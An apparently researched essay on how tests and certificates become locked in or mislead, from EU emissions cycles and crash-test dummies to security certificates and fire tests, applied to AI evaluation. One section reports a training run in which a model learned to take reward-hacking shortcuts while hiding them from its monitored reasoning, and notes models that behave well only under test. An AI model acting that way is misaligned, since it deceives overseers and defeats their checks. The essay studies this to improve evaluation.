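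Part of the gap's growth came from equipment such as air conditioning, which uses energy on the road but was switched off in the test. But Tietge and colleagues cite several studies that attribute most of the growth to manufacturers tuning cars to the test cycle and exploiting loopholes in the procedure. The timing supports this, since the gap tended to jump when manufacturers redesigned a model and grew faster after the EU set binding carbon dioxide limits in 2009. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the evidence, estimated a smaller effect: the margins allowed in certification contributed 10 to 20% to a total gap of about 40%.

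The limits rewarded this tuning. Suppose two manufacturers' cars both emit 160 grams per kilometre on the road. If the first manufacturer's cars emit 20% more on the road than in the test, their official figure is 133 grams, which misses the 2015 target of 130. If the second manufacturer's cars emit 40% more, their official figure is 114 grams, which meets the target even though the cars are no cleaner.

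The gap between official and actual fuel use varied a lot between models, so a single correction would not have made the official figures a fair guide for buyers. When a German magazine drove 600 cars very economically over the same route, some manufacturers' cars used up to 11.4% less fuel than their official figures, while others used 10 to 14.4% more. A known, constant gap is less harmful because regulators can correct for it.

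### How long Europe kept the old cycle

Regulators used the old cycle to certify new models for about 27 years, from 1990 until September 2017. During most of that time nobody in Europe had a finished replacement. In November 2007 a United Nations forum set up a group to plan one, and designers of the new cycle started work in September 2009. They collected driving data from several regions, cut the recordings into short trips and combined these at random to produce many draft cycles. Then they chose the draft that best matched the original data and adjusted it so that real cars could follow it.

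The length of the lock-in depends on when the better method counts as available:

| Better method | Date | Delay until new EU models had to use the new test |
|---|---|---|
| US five-cycle test, used for consumer information | 2006 | About 11 years |
| First version of the new driving cycle | Mid-2011 | About 6 years |
| Finished UN test procedure | March 2014 | About 3.5 years |

The 2014 date is the fairest starting point for measuring lock-in. The US test showed that a more realistic method was possible, but Europe would have had to adapt it. The 2011 version had only a cycle, without a full procedure for running the test. Counting from 2014, lock-in lasted about three and a half years for new models and a year longer for all new cars. Writing the new test took up most of the decade from 2007 to 2017.

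Equipment was probably a minor cause of the delay. The United Nations' *Global technical regulation No. 15* (2014) predicted that switching costs would be limited because laboratories regularly upgrade their equipment anyway. The law was harder to change. The EU had set its carbon dioxide targets in terms of the old cycle, so officials had to convert results from the new test back into old-cycle values until 2020. The United States also kept its original two test cycles for fuel economy standards when it adopted five for consumer information in 2006.

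The switch also gave manufacturers a new reason to overstate emissions, because the EU planned to set its later targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point measured on the new test. A higher starting point would make those targets easier to meet. The European Court of Auditors reported in *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) that the Commission examined 114 vehicles in 2018 and found declared values on average about 4.5% above measured ones. A 30% cut should take a car that emits 100 grams to 70, but if its manufacturer declares 104.5 grams, the same cut takes it only to about 73. The Commission decided to use the measured values for the starting point.

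### Nitrogen oxides and industry influence

The same driving cycle also measured nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. A better method was to fit portable equipment to a car and measure its exhaust on real roads, but the delay in adopting it was longer.

*Draft conclusions of the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, written by Gieseke and Gerbrandy for the European Parliament, states that the Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2004–05 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission's own research centre judged the portable method for road testing sufficiently robust in November 2010. Road testing became part of the approval process only in 2017, about six or seven years later.

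Gieseke and Gerbrandy accepted that technical work and EU procedure explained part of the delay, but the Commission and member states had also wanted to avoid burdening industry after the 2008 financial crisis. More than half of the working group's participants came from carmakers and other automotive companies, and few national governments took part. The draft also accused some governments, including those of France, Italy and Spain, of acting to delay the new test. The summary of the final report, the European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), said that the Commission had failed to use the means it had to adapt the tests in time.

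In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that recognised a laboratory test and turned on the full emissions controls only then. A test is easier for software to recognise when its sequence is public and never changes. Language models that distinguish evaluations from ordinary use create a similar problem, although nobody has to program them to do it.

The road test seems to have greatly reduced emissions. Diesel cars built to the previous two sets of EU rules emitted about 800 and 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on average. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car available in Germany had passed the road test, which required them to stay below 168, still about twice the laboratory limit of 80.

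### Is the replacement becoming locked in too?

The new laboratory test was much more accurate when it was first introduced. Among cars built in 2018, the average carbon dioxide gap was 7.7% for those tested under the new procedure and 32.7% for those tested under the old one, according to the ICCT (2024). By 2022 the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1%.

Those figures rely on drivers reporting their own fuel use. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry devices that record fuel use, and Díaz and colleagues used data from about 8 million of these cars. For cars with combustion engines, including hybrids that don't plug in, the gap was larger than in the driver-reported data, but it grew only from 18% in 2021 to 19% in 2023.

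Plug-in hybrids are a much bigger problem. By 2023 they emitted about five times as much CO2 on the road as their official figures indicated, mainly because the test assumed that people would drive on electricity far more than they do. The EU adjusted that assumption in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. But in June 2026 newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reported that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. The monitoring devices show when a test is wrong, and EU law requires the Commission to check whether official values remain representative, but manufacturers and legislators can still resist acting on the findings.

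### The average male crash-test dummy

A crash-test dummy has sensors that record forces and movements during a crash, and engineers use the readings to estimate how badly a person would be injured. General Motors developed the Hybrid III dummy in 1976 to represent an average American man, about 1.75 metres tall and weighing 78 kilograms. US regulators allowed it in their frontal crash tests from 1986.

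In 2000, US regulators added a small female crash-test dummy, about 1.5 metres tall and weighing 49 kilograms. Only about one American woman in twenty is smaller. The dummy's designers largely scaled down the male version, so it represents a small person better than it represents the differences between women's and men's bodies.

*Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) studied US crashes from 1998 to 2008 and found that belted women had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted men in comparable crashes (confidence interval 28% to 70%). *Automobile injury trends in the contemporary fleet* (Forman and colleagues, 2019) examined only frontal crashes, using data up to 2015. It found that women had 73% higher odds of serious injury than men after adjusting for crash severity, age, height, body mass index and the car's model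 year. If a man's chance of serious injury in a given crash were 2%, a woman's would be about 3.4%.

Neither study shows how much of this difference a better dummy would have removed. Women may be more vulnerable in some crashes no matter how engineers test cars, and statistical adjustments can't account for every difference between crashes. The difference in deaths also seems to have shrunk. The US road safety agency estimated in 2022 that women's risk of dying was about 18% higher than men's in cars from model years 1960 to 2009, and about 6% higher in those from 2010 to 2020.

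The Hybrid III male dummy was almost 50 years old by 2025, but the better alternatives are much newer. A more lifelike male dummy called THOR entered Europe's consumer crash tests in 2020, and US regulators proposed adding it to their rules in 2023. US lock-in to the older male dummy had therefore lasted about five years by 2025, counting from THOR's first routine use in Europe. In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation unveiled the design of a small female THOR, which still had to go through rulemaking before the government could use it in its tests.

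Under the strict definition, the female dummy shows very little lock-in, even though women waited decades for it, because most of that delay came before the better instrument was ready. An established test may have contributed to the delay, since few people will pay for an instrument that no rule requires.

Replacing a crash-test dummy is also legally difficult. US regulations specify each dummy down to its engineering drawings, and injury limits depend on which dummy is used. THOR measures chest compression at several points, while the older Hybrid III measures it at one, so regulators can't simply apply the Hybrid III limit to THOR.

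### Why Euro NCAP can revise its tests

Euro NCAP, the European programme that adopted THOR in 2020, has published safety ratings for new cars since 1997. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers support it. It has usually revised its protocols about every two years, and has planned a three-year cycle from 2026.

Euro NCAP can make its tests harder without asking a legislature to choose a new limit, mainly because its ratings have no direct legal force. A car must pass the EU's legal approval tests before anyone can sell it, but it doesn't need any Euro NCAP stars. Manufacturers follow the new protocols anyway because they want good ratings. Euro NCAP publishes its plans years ahead to give them time to redesign their cars.

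Euro NCAP accepts that old and new ratings won't be comparable. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although it was still largely the same car. Each rating shows its year, so buyers can tell which version of the test applied. A regulator that had approved the Punto under a legal standard would have had to decide whether the car could stay on sale.

Euro NCAP's flexibility has limits. It kept the same basic frontal crash test from 1997 until 2020, though it added other tests and made the scoring stricter. Manufacturers can also still sell a car that earns no stars. Legal standards can prevent such sales, which is partly why they are harder to revise.

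### Which causes apply to AI tests

Equipment causes less lock-in for AI tests than for car tests. Most AI tests are software, which a laboratory can copy and run without building a new crash hall or buying rollers. AISI replaced its cyber ranges with harder ones within months, and ARC Prize added a second set-up to ARC-AGI-3 while the test was in use. The human work of writing new tasks, timing experts on them and checking that the scoring works is more expensive.

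Tuning to the test is probably a bigger problem for AI than for cars. A carmaker could fully exploit the driving cycle only when it redesigned a model, which is partly why the gap between official and real-world fuel use took more than a decade to peak. An AI developer can train on tasks that resemble the test and release an updated model a few months later, so a score could become misleading much faster. There may also be no equivalent of a fuel meter to check the score against real use, since nobody can safely let a model attack a real company to measure its ability.

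AISI keeps its token limit despite knowing that it is too low, which is the clearest sign so far that the need for comparable results can stop an AI test from being updated. Testers can address this by running the old and new versions side by side for a while, or by running last year's models on this year's test if they still have access to them. But if the new tasks are so hard that every older model scores zero, testers learn little from the results about how those models compare. A model that solves 95 of 100 old tasks may solve none of the new ones, and no formula converts the first score into the second.

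A law that cites an AI test would face the same problem with its pass mark. If the law requires stricter safeguards for any model that solves 50 of 100 named tasks, there is no obvious equivalent to 50 on a new set of tasks. Lawmakers could avoid naming the tasks by basing the rule on an ability, such as breaking into a defended network, and letting an agency choose the test. The agency would still have to set a new threshold each time it changed the test, and developers whose models were close to the threshold would have a reason to dispute it. A sunset clause would force a review of the threshold but wouldn't determine what the new one should be.

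The developers with the most to gain from an old test would probably also have the most expertise. A committee revising a test for frontier models would need people who understand those models, and many of those people work for the companies that build them. The working group on road emissions had a similar imbalance, and several governments that could have corrected it didn't attend.

How long an early test persists depends largely on whether passing it has legal consequences. A public body could publish dated AI ratings, as Euro NCAP does for cars, and replace the tasks whenever they became too easy for current models. Once a score decides whether a developer can release a model, changing the test changes which models developers may sell. Judging by the driving cycle, the change could take three or four years after a better test is finished; judging by the road test for nitrogen oxides,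 it could take six or seven. These are only two cases, both from one industry in Europe, but neither delay was mainly due to the cost of equipment, so cheap software would not have removed it.

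## Whether a weak certificate is worse than none

Being stuck with an old test is worst when false assurance causes more harm than the test prevents. Even a poor test usually stops a few dangerous systems, so its net effect depends on how much extra harm a pass can cause.

A pass can increase danger in four ways:

- Users relax. They use the certified product more often, for riskier work or with fewer precautions.
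- Buyers and regulators stop looking. A buyer who would have run its own checks accepts the certificate instead, and the regulator turns to other problems.
- Weak firms seek the badge most. A firm that customers already trust gains little from a certificate, while a firm with something to hide may gain a lot.
- Developers optimise for the test. They raise the score without improving the property behind it, so a pass means less than it used to.

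A dangerous system that passes does more harm when users are less careful and regulators pay less attention. Self-selection and training to the test increase the share of dangerous systems among those that pass.

### A worked example

Suppose one AI system in five is dangerous. A test fails 60% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, and developers don't deploy systems that fail. Out of 100 systems, 8 of the 20 dangerous ones pass, along with 72 of the 80 safe ones. A system that passes therefore has a 10% chance of being dangerous, down from 20% without the test.

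Harm also depends on exposure, meaning how much people use a system and how far they rely on it without other safeguards. If exposure stays the same, the test reduces harm by 60%, because 8 dangerous systems are in use instead of 20. But if a pass raises exposure to more than 2.5 times its original level (20 divided by 8), total harm is greater than with no test.

Now suppose developers train their systems to do well on the test, and the test then fails only 20% of the dangerous ones. The systems are as dangerous as before, but 16 of the 20 dangerous ones now pass.

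| | Dangerous systems in use | Safe systems in use | Share that is dangerous | Rise in exposure that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20 | 80 | 20% | – |
| Original test | 8 | 72 | 10% | 2.5 times |
| After training to the test | 16 | 72 | 18% | 1.25 times |

If exposure rises by half, the original test still reduces harm by 40%, but once developers train models to pass it, the same rise leaves harm 20% higher than with no test.

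Some extra use is reasonable, since a system that passes the original test is half as likely to be dangerous. Extra use also has benefits, which the example ignores. The problem arises when people respond to a weak test as if it were a strong one. They usually see only that the system passed, so they might triple their use after either version of the test.

### Privacy seals on websites

When certification is voluntary, it matters who applies. Suppose the test in our example is the original one, but developers can still sell a system without a certificate. Every developer of a dangerous system applies, but only 30% of developers of safe systems do. The test then certifies 8 dangerous systems and about 22 safe ones. About 27% of the certified systems are dangerous, compared with 17% of the uncertified ones, although the test is as good as before.

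*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) shows that, in general, a certificate should make people more confident only if trustworthy parties are more likely to receive it than untrustworthy ones, counting those that never apply. In the example, this condition fails once developers of dangerous systems are more than 2.25 times as likely to apply as developers of safe ones.

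Edelman then tested whether this had happened to the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. He compared the seals' member lists with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a different email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

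Among roughly half a million popular sites, 924 had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of them (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained statistically significant after Edelman allowed for a site's traffic and type. It also held among sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's checks.

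The seal seems to have become less reliable as it spread. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified sites in January 2006. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and that later applicants benefited from the reputation those companies had given the seal. However, he had no ratings from the earlier years, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when he studied it.

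TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without affecting Edelman's comparison, because a site can improve its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe's rules also didn't restrict software downloads, so some of the sites that SiteAdvisor marked down may have fully deserved their seals. Visitors who took the seal as a sign of general honesty were still worse informed than if they had ignored it. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which gave him an interest in its ratings being taken seriously.)

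Visitors do seem to have relaxed. One certified company credited the seal with an increase in registrations, and Edelman cites research showing that merchants with seals on comparison shopping sites could charge more without losing customers. The US government had also relied on the seals, which the Federal Trade Commission endorsed in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

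A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) untrustworthy. This is weak evidence that the seal helped, because the difference from other sites wasn't statistically significant, and among more complex sites the estimate pointed the other way. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mostly on what they said about themselves. But the detailed checks caused a backlog, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants.

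Edelman's study is the only case here that compares certified products with similar uncertified ones. The other cases show how people came to trust a weak certificate, but not whether those people would have been safer without it.

### Certified security products

Governments and banks have relied on security certificates for decades. Two of the main schemes are the Common Criteria and FIPS 140, a US standard for devices and software that perform encryption. Both grew partly out of the US government's Orange Book, which graded computer systems by how far users could trust them with secrets. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) records a panellist saying of systems with the Orange Book's C2 rating that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

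Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace part of the problem to who does the testing. The National Security Agency evaluated products itself under the Orange Book, but under the newer schemes the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, so a laboratory that asks fewer questions may win more business. A government body reviews the laboratory's report and can revoke its licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where one had revoked a licence. Laboratories with high standards complained of losing customers.

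A certificate can also cover the wrong part of a product. IBM's 4758, a device for storing banks' encryption keys, earned the highest FIPS 140 level for its hardware, which had tamper-detecting mesh and sensors for temperature and X-rays. The evaluation didn't cover the software that controlled access to the keys. That software released a key only if it was encrypted under a second, 112-bit key, which was too long to guess. But it also made 56-bit keys for older systems, and in 2001 an attacker could find one of those in two days by trying every possibility. Because the software didn't check that the two halves of a 112-bit key belonged together, an attacker could join two 56-bit keys they had found, make the device release its other keys encrypted under the result, and read them all.

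Murdoch and colleagues also describe a card payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300, that criminals could tap by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. The UK banking body had approved it as "Common Criteria evaluated". A licensed laboratory had tested the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate, and the researchers couldn't identify the laboratory. Customers were unlikely to notice the difference between "evaluated" and "certified".

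Certificates also affected people who had never chosen to rely on them. When customers disputed card payments, banks asked courts to accept certification as evidence that the system was sound, often without disclosing the reports. When the reports were withheld, courts couldn't see what the testers had left out, and customers couldn't get an expert to explain it.

The best-known failure of a genuine certificate is ROCA, a flaw researchers disclosed in 2017. An encryption library in Infineon chips produced keys with a predictable structure, which made it practical to work out some private keys from the public ones. According to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' own account, the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified to FIPS 140-2 and to Common Criteria level EAL5+, which is well above the basic levels. Hackaday's *Bad RSA Library Leaves Millions of Keys Vulnerable* (2017)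 reports that researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be hundreds of times higher. The affected products included 750,000 Estonian identity cards. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) told EU institutions to replace vulnerable keys and devices.

The way certificates referred to one another also made it harder to find out who was affected. In June 2017 an Austrian company sent EU governments a warning that named two certified products and the firm that had assembled them, but not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), Estonia's government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before an election in which people could use the cards to vote online.

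ROCA doesn't show how well certification works on average, because people remember the certificates that failed. Janovsky and colleagues provide better evidence. They matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates against a public database of security flaws, leaving smartcards out of the main analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. Assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of flaws found in a product (−0.02), but the flaws tended to be less severe at higher levels (−0.28). So the levels seem to carry some information, though probably less than buyers would expect given what they cost. The study didn't compare certified products with uncertified ones.

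About 59% of the flaws became public only after certification, too late for the evaluators to act on them. The other 41% were public before the certificate's date, though some may not have affected the exact version certified. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before it.

Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products for a US laboratory, explains in *SoK* why a certificate can be accurate and still mislead. The certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. For many products, the search for weaknesses consists of looking up known flaws and testing the product against an attacker with limited time and standard equipment. Buyers tend to imagine that the testing involved skilled attackers working for weeks. The evaluators know which features they tested thoroughly and which they barely touched, but buyers mostly see only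 whether the product was certified.

The certificate can discourage repairs. When a vendor issues a security update, the customer can either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a known flaw. A certificate can be extended to minor updates, but this takes longer than attackers need. Patel's account is based on one person's experience and published documents, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

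### Fire tests

A small-scale fire test can make a building material seem safer than it is. In 1973 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against about two dozen plastics manufacturers, their trade association and the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), which publishes test standards. According to the complaint, the industry had used such tests to sell foam plastics as "self-extinguishing" or "non-burning", although the foams could burn fiercely in real fires.

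In one such test, a technician held a flame to a small strip of foam and watched to see whether it went out. In a room lined with the same foam, burning surfaces heat each other and hot gases collect under the ceiling, so the fire can spread very quickly. A builder who believed the label had little reason to cover the foam with a fire-resistant barrier. In 1974 the companies agreed to stop using such terms and to pay for a $5 million research programme. The settlement meant the commission never had to prove its allegations.

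The failures behind the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, involved dishonesty as well as weak tests. British guidance allowed some cladding on tall buildings if its surface met "Class 0", a rating based on small-scale tests. In 2001 the government commissioned a large-scale test of aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the type later used on the tower. The panels burned violently, but the government did not publish the result or tighten the guidance, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report of September 2024.

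The Inquiry found that manufacturers had deliberately manipulated tests and misled the market. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, failed a large-scale test with it in early 2014. It passed a second test that May after adding fire-resistant boards at critical points, then sold the insulation as suitable for tall buildings without mentioning the boards. Another manufacturer, Kingspan, used one successful test of a complete wall to claim that its insulation was suitable for any tall building, though it knew the result applied only to that wall.

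The routes to danger reinforced each other here. Manufacturers optimised for the test, certification bodies accepted much of what manufacturers told them, and the companies refurbishing the tower assumed that somebody else had checked. It is hard to say what those companies would have done without certificates. They might have used the same materials because they were cheap, but Celotex would have found it much harder to sell its insulation for the tower without a claim that it had passed a test for tall buildings.

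### AI scores that improve when behaviour doesn't

An AI developer can produce a misleading result without intending to cheat, as Google did in a training run it described in October 2026. During training, a model earns a reward for completing tasks, and it can sometimes collect that reward through a shortcut, such as code that passes the checks without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google penalised shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

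Over the run, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone monitoring the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

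Hidden shortcuts increased more than the percentages alone indicate. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, a model that took 100 at the start would take 126 at the end, and the number it hid would roughly quadruple, from about 11 to about 46.

The indicator improved because the model could avoid the penalty and still earn the reward by using the shortcut but leaving it out of its reasoning. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result comes from one small run that did not lead to a production model, so other models may respond less strongly.

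If a safety standard had counted these terms and required developers to halve them, the model would have passed at the end of the run, when it was taking more shortcuts and hiding more of them. A model that recognises tests could also pass without being safe, by behaving well only during tests.

Scores can also rise because models are becoming generally more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined models' results on standard capability tests into a single score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many safety results rose closely with general capability, including those on some popular tests of truthfulness and ethical judgement. If a regulator set a pass mark on one of these tests, each new generation of models would probably pass more easily. Those models would also be better at causing harm, so the pass might reassure people just when they needed to be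 more careful. Results on some other safety benchmarks had little connection with capability, or worsened as it rose, so those benchmarks would be harder to pass just by building a bigger model.

Weak measures may be common in the tools companies already use to manage AI. A World Privacy Forum report cited by the UK government found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

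Regulators can also stop reacting to tests that models fail. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have often published worrying test results alongside a model with no visible effect on its release, which gets everyone used to doing nothing. If no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can cite the earlier warnings as a reason to ignore the next ones. Leicht proposes that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release. This political argument isn't backed by measurements, but it suggests that even an honest test can lose its value if nobody has to act on the result.

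### Can a narrow certificate still inform people?

Defenders of certification can reply that most of these failures happened because people read too much into a pass, or because sellers encouraged them to. A certificate that states exactly what testers checked, expires on a set date and comes with a public record of failures should still be useful. In the worked example, a buyer who knows that one passing system in ten is dangerous can keep other safeguards in place, so exposure need not rise anywhere near 2.5 times.

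The evidence is strongest for publishing failed tests. If the British government had published its 2001 cladding test, architects and fire services would have had sixteen years' warning about that kind of panel. Celotex's customers would have asked harder questions about the second test if they had known about the first.

Hidden failures weaken a certificate even when the test stays the same. Suppose a dangerous AI system has a 40% chance of passing each time, and its developer can try three times and publish only the best result. If the attempts are independent, the system has a 78% chance of passing at least once. Exposure then has to rise to less than 1.3 times its original level to cancel the certificate's benefit, compared with 2.5 times for a single attempt. That threshold is almost as low as when developers train to the test.

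Public reports also help after something goes wrong. Because the Common Criteria scheme publishes its documents, Janovsky and colleagues could start from the two products in the Austrian warning and find more than a hundred certificates that referred to the vulnerable chips. But the search didn't lead directly to Estonia's cards, which used a different chip. The payment terminal had no public report to search.

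An expiry date would have helped with TRUSTe's seal only if renewal had involved a serious check. Sites already renewed their seals, yet Edelman cites a count of only two revocations in ten years. Murdoch and colleagues, who would also require a new evaluation when criminals become more capable, note that certificates for payment terminals usually expire only after the product has been discontinued. AI developers change their models so often that a certificate would have to name the exact version and lapse when the developer changed it significantly.

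Stating a narrow scope has the least support. Common Criteria certificates already state one, and Patel finds that buyers rarely open the documents that explain it. Kingspan's test also had a narrow scope, yet the company claimed a much wider one. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, while the sites that paid for the seal displayed it where visitors signed up. ASTM's fire standards now include a warning that a test under controlled conditions does not by itself measure the hazard of a real fire, but a builder who sees only the product's label may never read it.

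The scope therefore has to affect what people can do with the product. For example, an AI certificate based on an undefended cyber range could allow a developer to offer the model only to a limited number of vetted customers, with monitoring, until the model passed a harder test. That would limit exposure even if some customers didn't read the report. In the worked example, the original test would still provide some benefit if a regulator kept exposure below twice its original level. Once developers had trained their models to pass that test, the same limit would be too loose, and total harm could be up to 60% higher than with no test.

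## Whether early standards improve measurement or crowd out better methods

A weak early standard could still be worth having if it leads researchers to a sound test sooner (the effect m in the simple model). It could also delay that test by drawing people away from better methods.

*Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation* (Ho and O'Sullivan, 2015) reviews how scholars classify standards by timing. Committees write anticipatory standards, such as Bluetooth, when a technology is first introduced, to define the concepts and features people need to try it out. Participatory standards, such as the one for 56-kilobit modems, develop alongside the products, and responsive standards codify something that has already sold well. Many standards mix these types. GSM, the mobile phone standard, partly laid out a platform for future growth and partly followed market feedback.

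Byrne and Golder, in *The diffusion of anticipatory standards*, date the shift towards anticipatory standards to the late 1980s, when standards bodies were struggling to keep up with computing. Proponents hoped these standards would act as "change agents" and keep the market from settling on something worse. But a committee may fill a standard with irrelevant details because nobody knows yet what users need. Waiting too long can also cause problems, which Ho and O'Sullivan illustrate with incompatible television transmission systems.

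Most of these examples concern compatibility. Two phones have to use the same signals, and almost any agreed signal will do. A shared safety test also has to measure the right thing, so the case for setting a standard early depends on whether using a flawed test helps people fix it.

### How a shared procedure can correct itself

Suppose several laboratories follow the same written procedure on the same object and get different results. The difference must come from chance, a mistake, or something the procedure left open. If they can find the cause, they can change the procedure and try again. When every laboratory uses its own method, they learn much less from disagreement, because any of the many differences between their methods could explain it.

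The philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. In The HPS Podcast's summary, people begin from an imperfect position and use the results of their inquiry to correct it. Chang's main example, in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is the thermometer. Checking a thermometer requires knowing the true temperature, which you need a thermometer to find out. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that scientists first had to decide what counted as a fixed point and how to compare different instruments.

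In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer only by whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much better. He could therefore prefer air thermometers without knowing the true temperature.

Iteration is not guaranteed to work. *Growth From Uncertainty* (Lavelle, 2023) uses Chang's idea to argue that research on infants' minds can advance despite many failed replications. But that requires researchers to investigate why the replications failed, and a laboratory that only wants a certificate has little reason to do so.

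### The ohm

In the early decades of telegraphy, each company had its own standard of electrical resistance (Jayson, 2015, *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System*). In 1861, the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to propose a common one. IEEE's *Standardisation of the OHM* lists William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), James Clerk Maxwell and Fleeming Jenkin as its leading members.

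The committee considered several kinds of wire, as well as a column of mercury that Werner Siemens had proposed. It chose a unit based on the metric system and close in size to what telegraph engineers needed. *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867* describes how, in 1865, the committee had coils made to that resistance and offered copies for sale. It issued this standard when telegraph cables were already in wide use, but before anyone could determine resistance in metric units very accurately.

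The committee got the value wrong. In the 1870s other physicists repeated the measurement by different methods, and their results put the unit anywhere from about 2% too small to about 2% too large. Lord Rayleigh and Eleanor Sidgwick reported in *On the specific resistance of mercury* (1883) that it was 1.35% too small. They still thought it undesirable to drop the unit at that stage, and wanted to connect it with Siemens's mercury unit.

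The error did little harm to telegraph engineers. Suppose an undamaged cable has a resistance of 10 units per kilometre, and an engineer measures 1,000 units between the shore and a fault. The fault is 100 kilometres away even if every unit is 1.35% too small, because the error affects both figures equally.

International congresses later defined the ohm as the resistance of a column of mercury. The column was 106 centimetres long in the 1884 definition and 106.3 in the 1893 one, a change of about 0.3%. When laboratories moved to the modern definition in 1948, they found that the 1893 ohm was about 0.05% too large. Each correction was much smaller than the one before.

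AI testers lack two advantages that these physicists had. Anyone could convert an old resistance measurement by multiplying it by 0.9865, but testers can't convert scores on old tasks this way. The coils kept nearly the same resistance for years, so later experimenters could measure the same object again, but a developer may change or withdraw a frontier model within months.

### A toxicity test in five laboratories

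Nanoparticle toxicity testing is a modern case that is closer to AI testing, because the tests are done on living things that are hard to control. In 2008 researchers concluded that other laboratories could not replicate some published results. Several groups then wrote shared procedures and compared their results.

*Toward Achieving Harmonization in a Nanocytotoxicity Assay Measurement Through an Interlaboratory Comparison* (Elliott, Rösslein and colleagues, 2017) reports a comparison among five laboratories in the United States, Europe and Asia. They used the MTS assay, in which living cells change the colour of a dye. A technician grows human lung cancer cells in small wells, adds nanoparticles at increasing concentrations, waits a day or two, then adds the dye. Less colour means fewer living cells. The result is the EC50, the nanoparticle concentration that halves the colour reading.

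All five laboratories received the same nanoparticles and cells. They also tested cadmium sulfate, a dissolved poison with a well-known effect, to check that the assay was working. The table gives results for one of the two batches of cells, without blood serum in the liquid.

| | Consensus EC50 | 95% interval | Width of that interval | Average width within one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoparticles | 22.1 mg/L | 16.9–27.2 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
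| Cadmium sulfate | 49.7 µmol/L | 47.5–51.5 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

With cadmium sulfate, results from different laboratories agreed about as well as repeated results from the same laboratory. With nanoparticles, most of the uncertainty came from differences between laboratories, so a single laboratory could have repeated the test many times and thought it far more precise than it was.

The study traced several of the causes:

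- **Rinsing.** One laboratory got an unusually low EC50 with one batch of cells. It had been removing the rinsing liquid by vacuum, which seems to have pulled cells off the plate. When it switched to a gentler method and repeated the cadmium test, its results matched the consensus. Nobody had expected rinsing to matter.
- **Cell identity.** The two batches of cells had the same name and grew at the same rate, but came from different suppliers and differed in one genetic marker. One batch tolerated twice as much cadmium as the other.
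- **Leftover particles.** In three laboratories, nanoparticles probably remained in the wells and affected the colour reading.

Elliott and colleagues built eight kinds of control into each plate, such as wells with no cells. They argue that without these controls, the comparison would have shown how much the laboratories disagreed, but not which step caused the disagreement.

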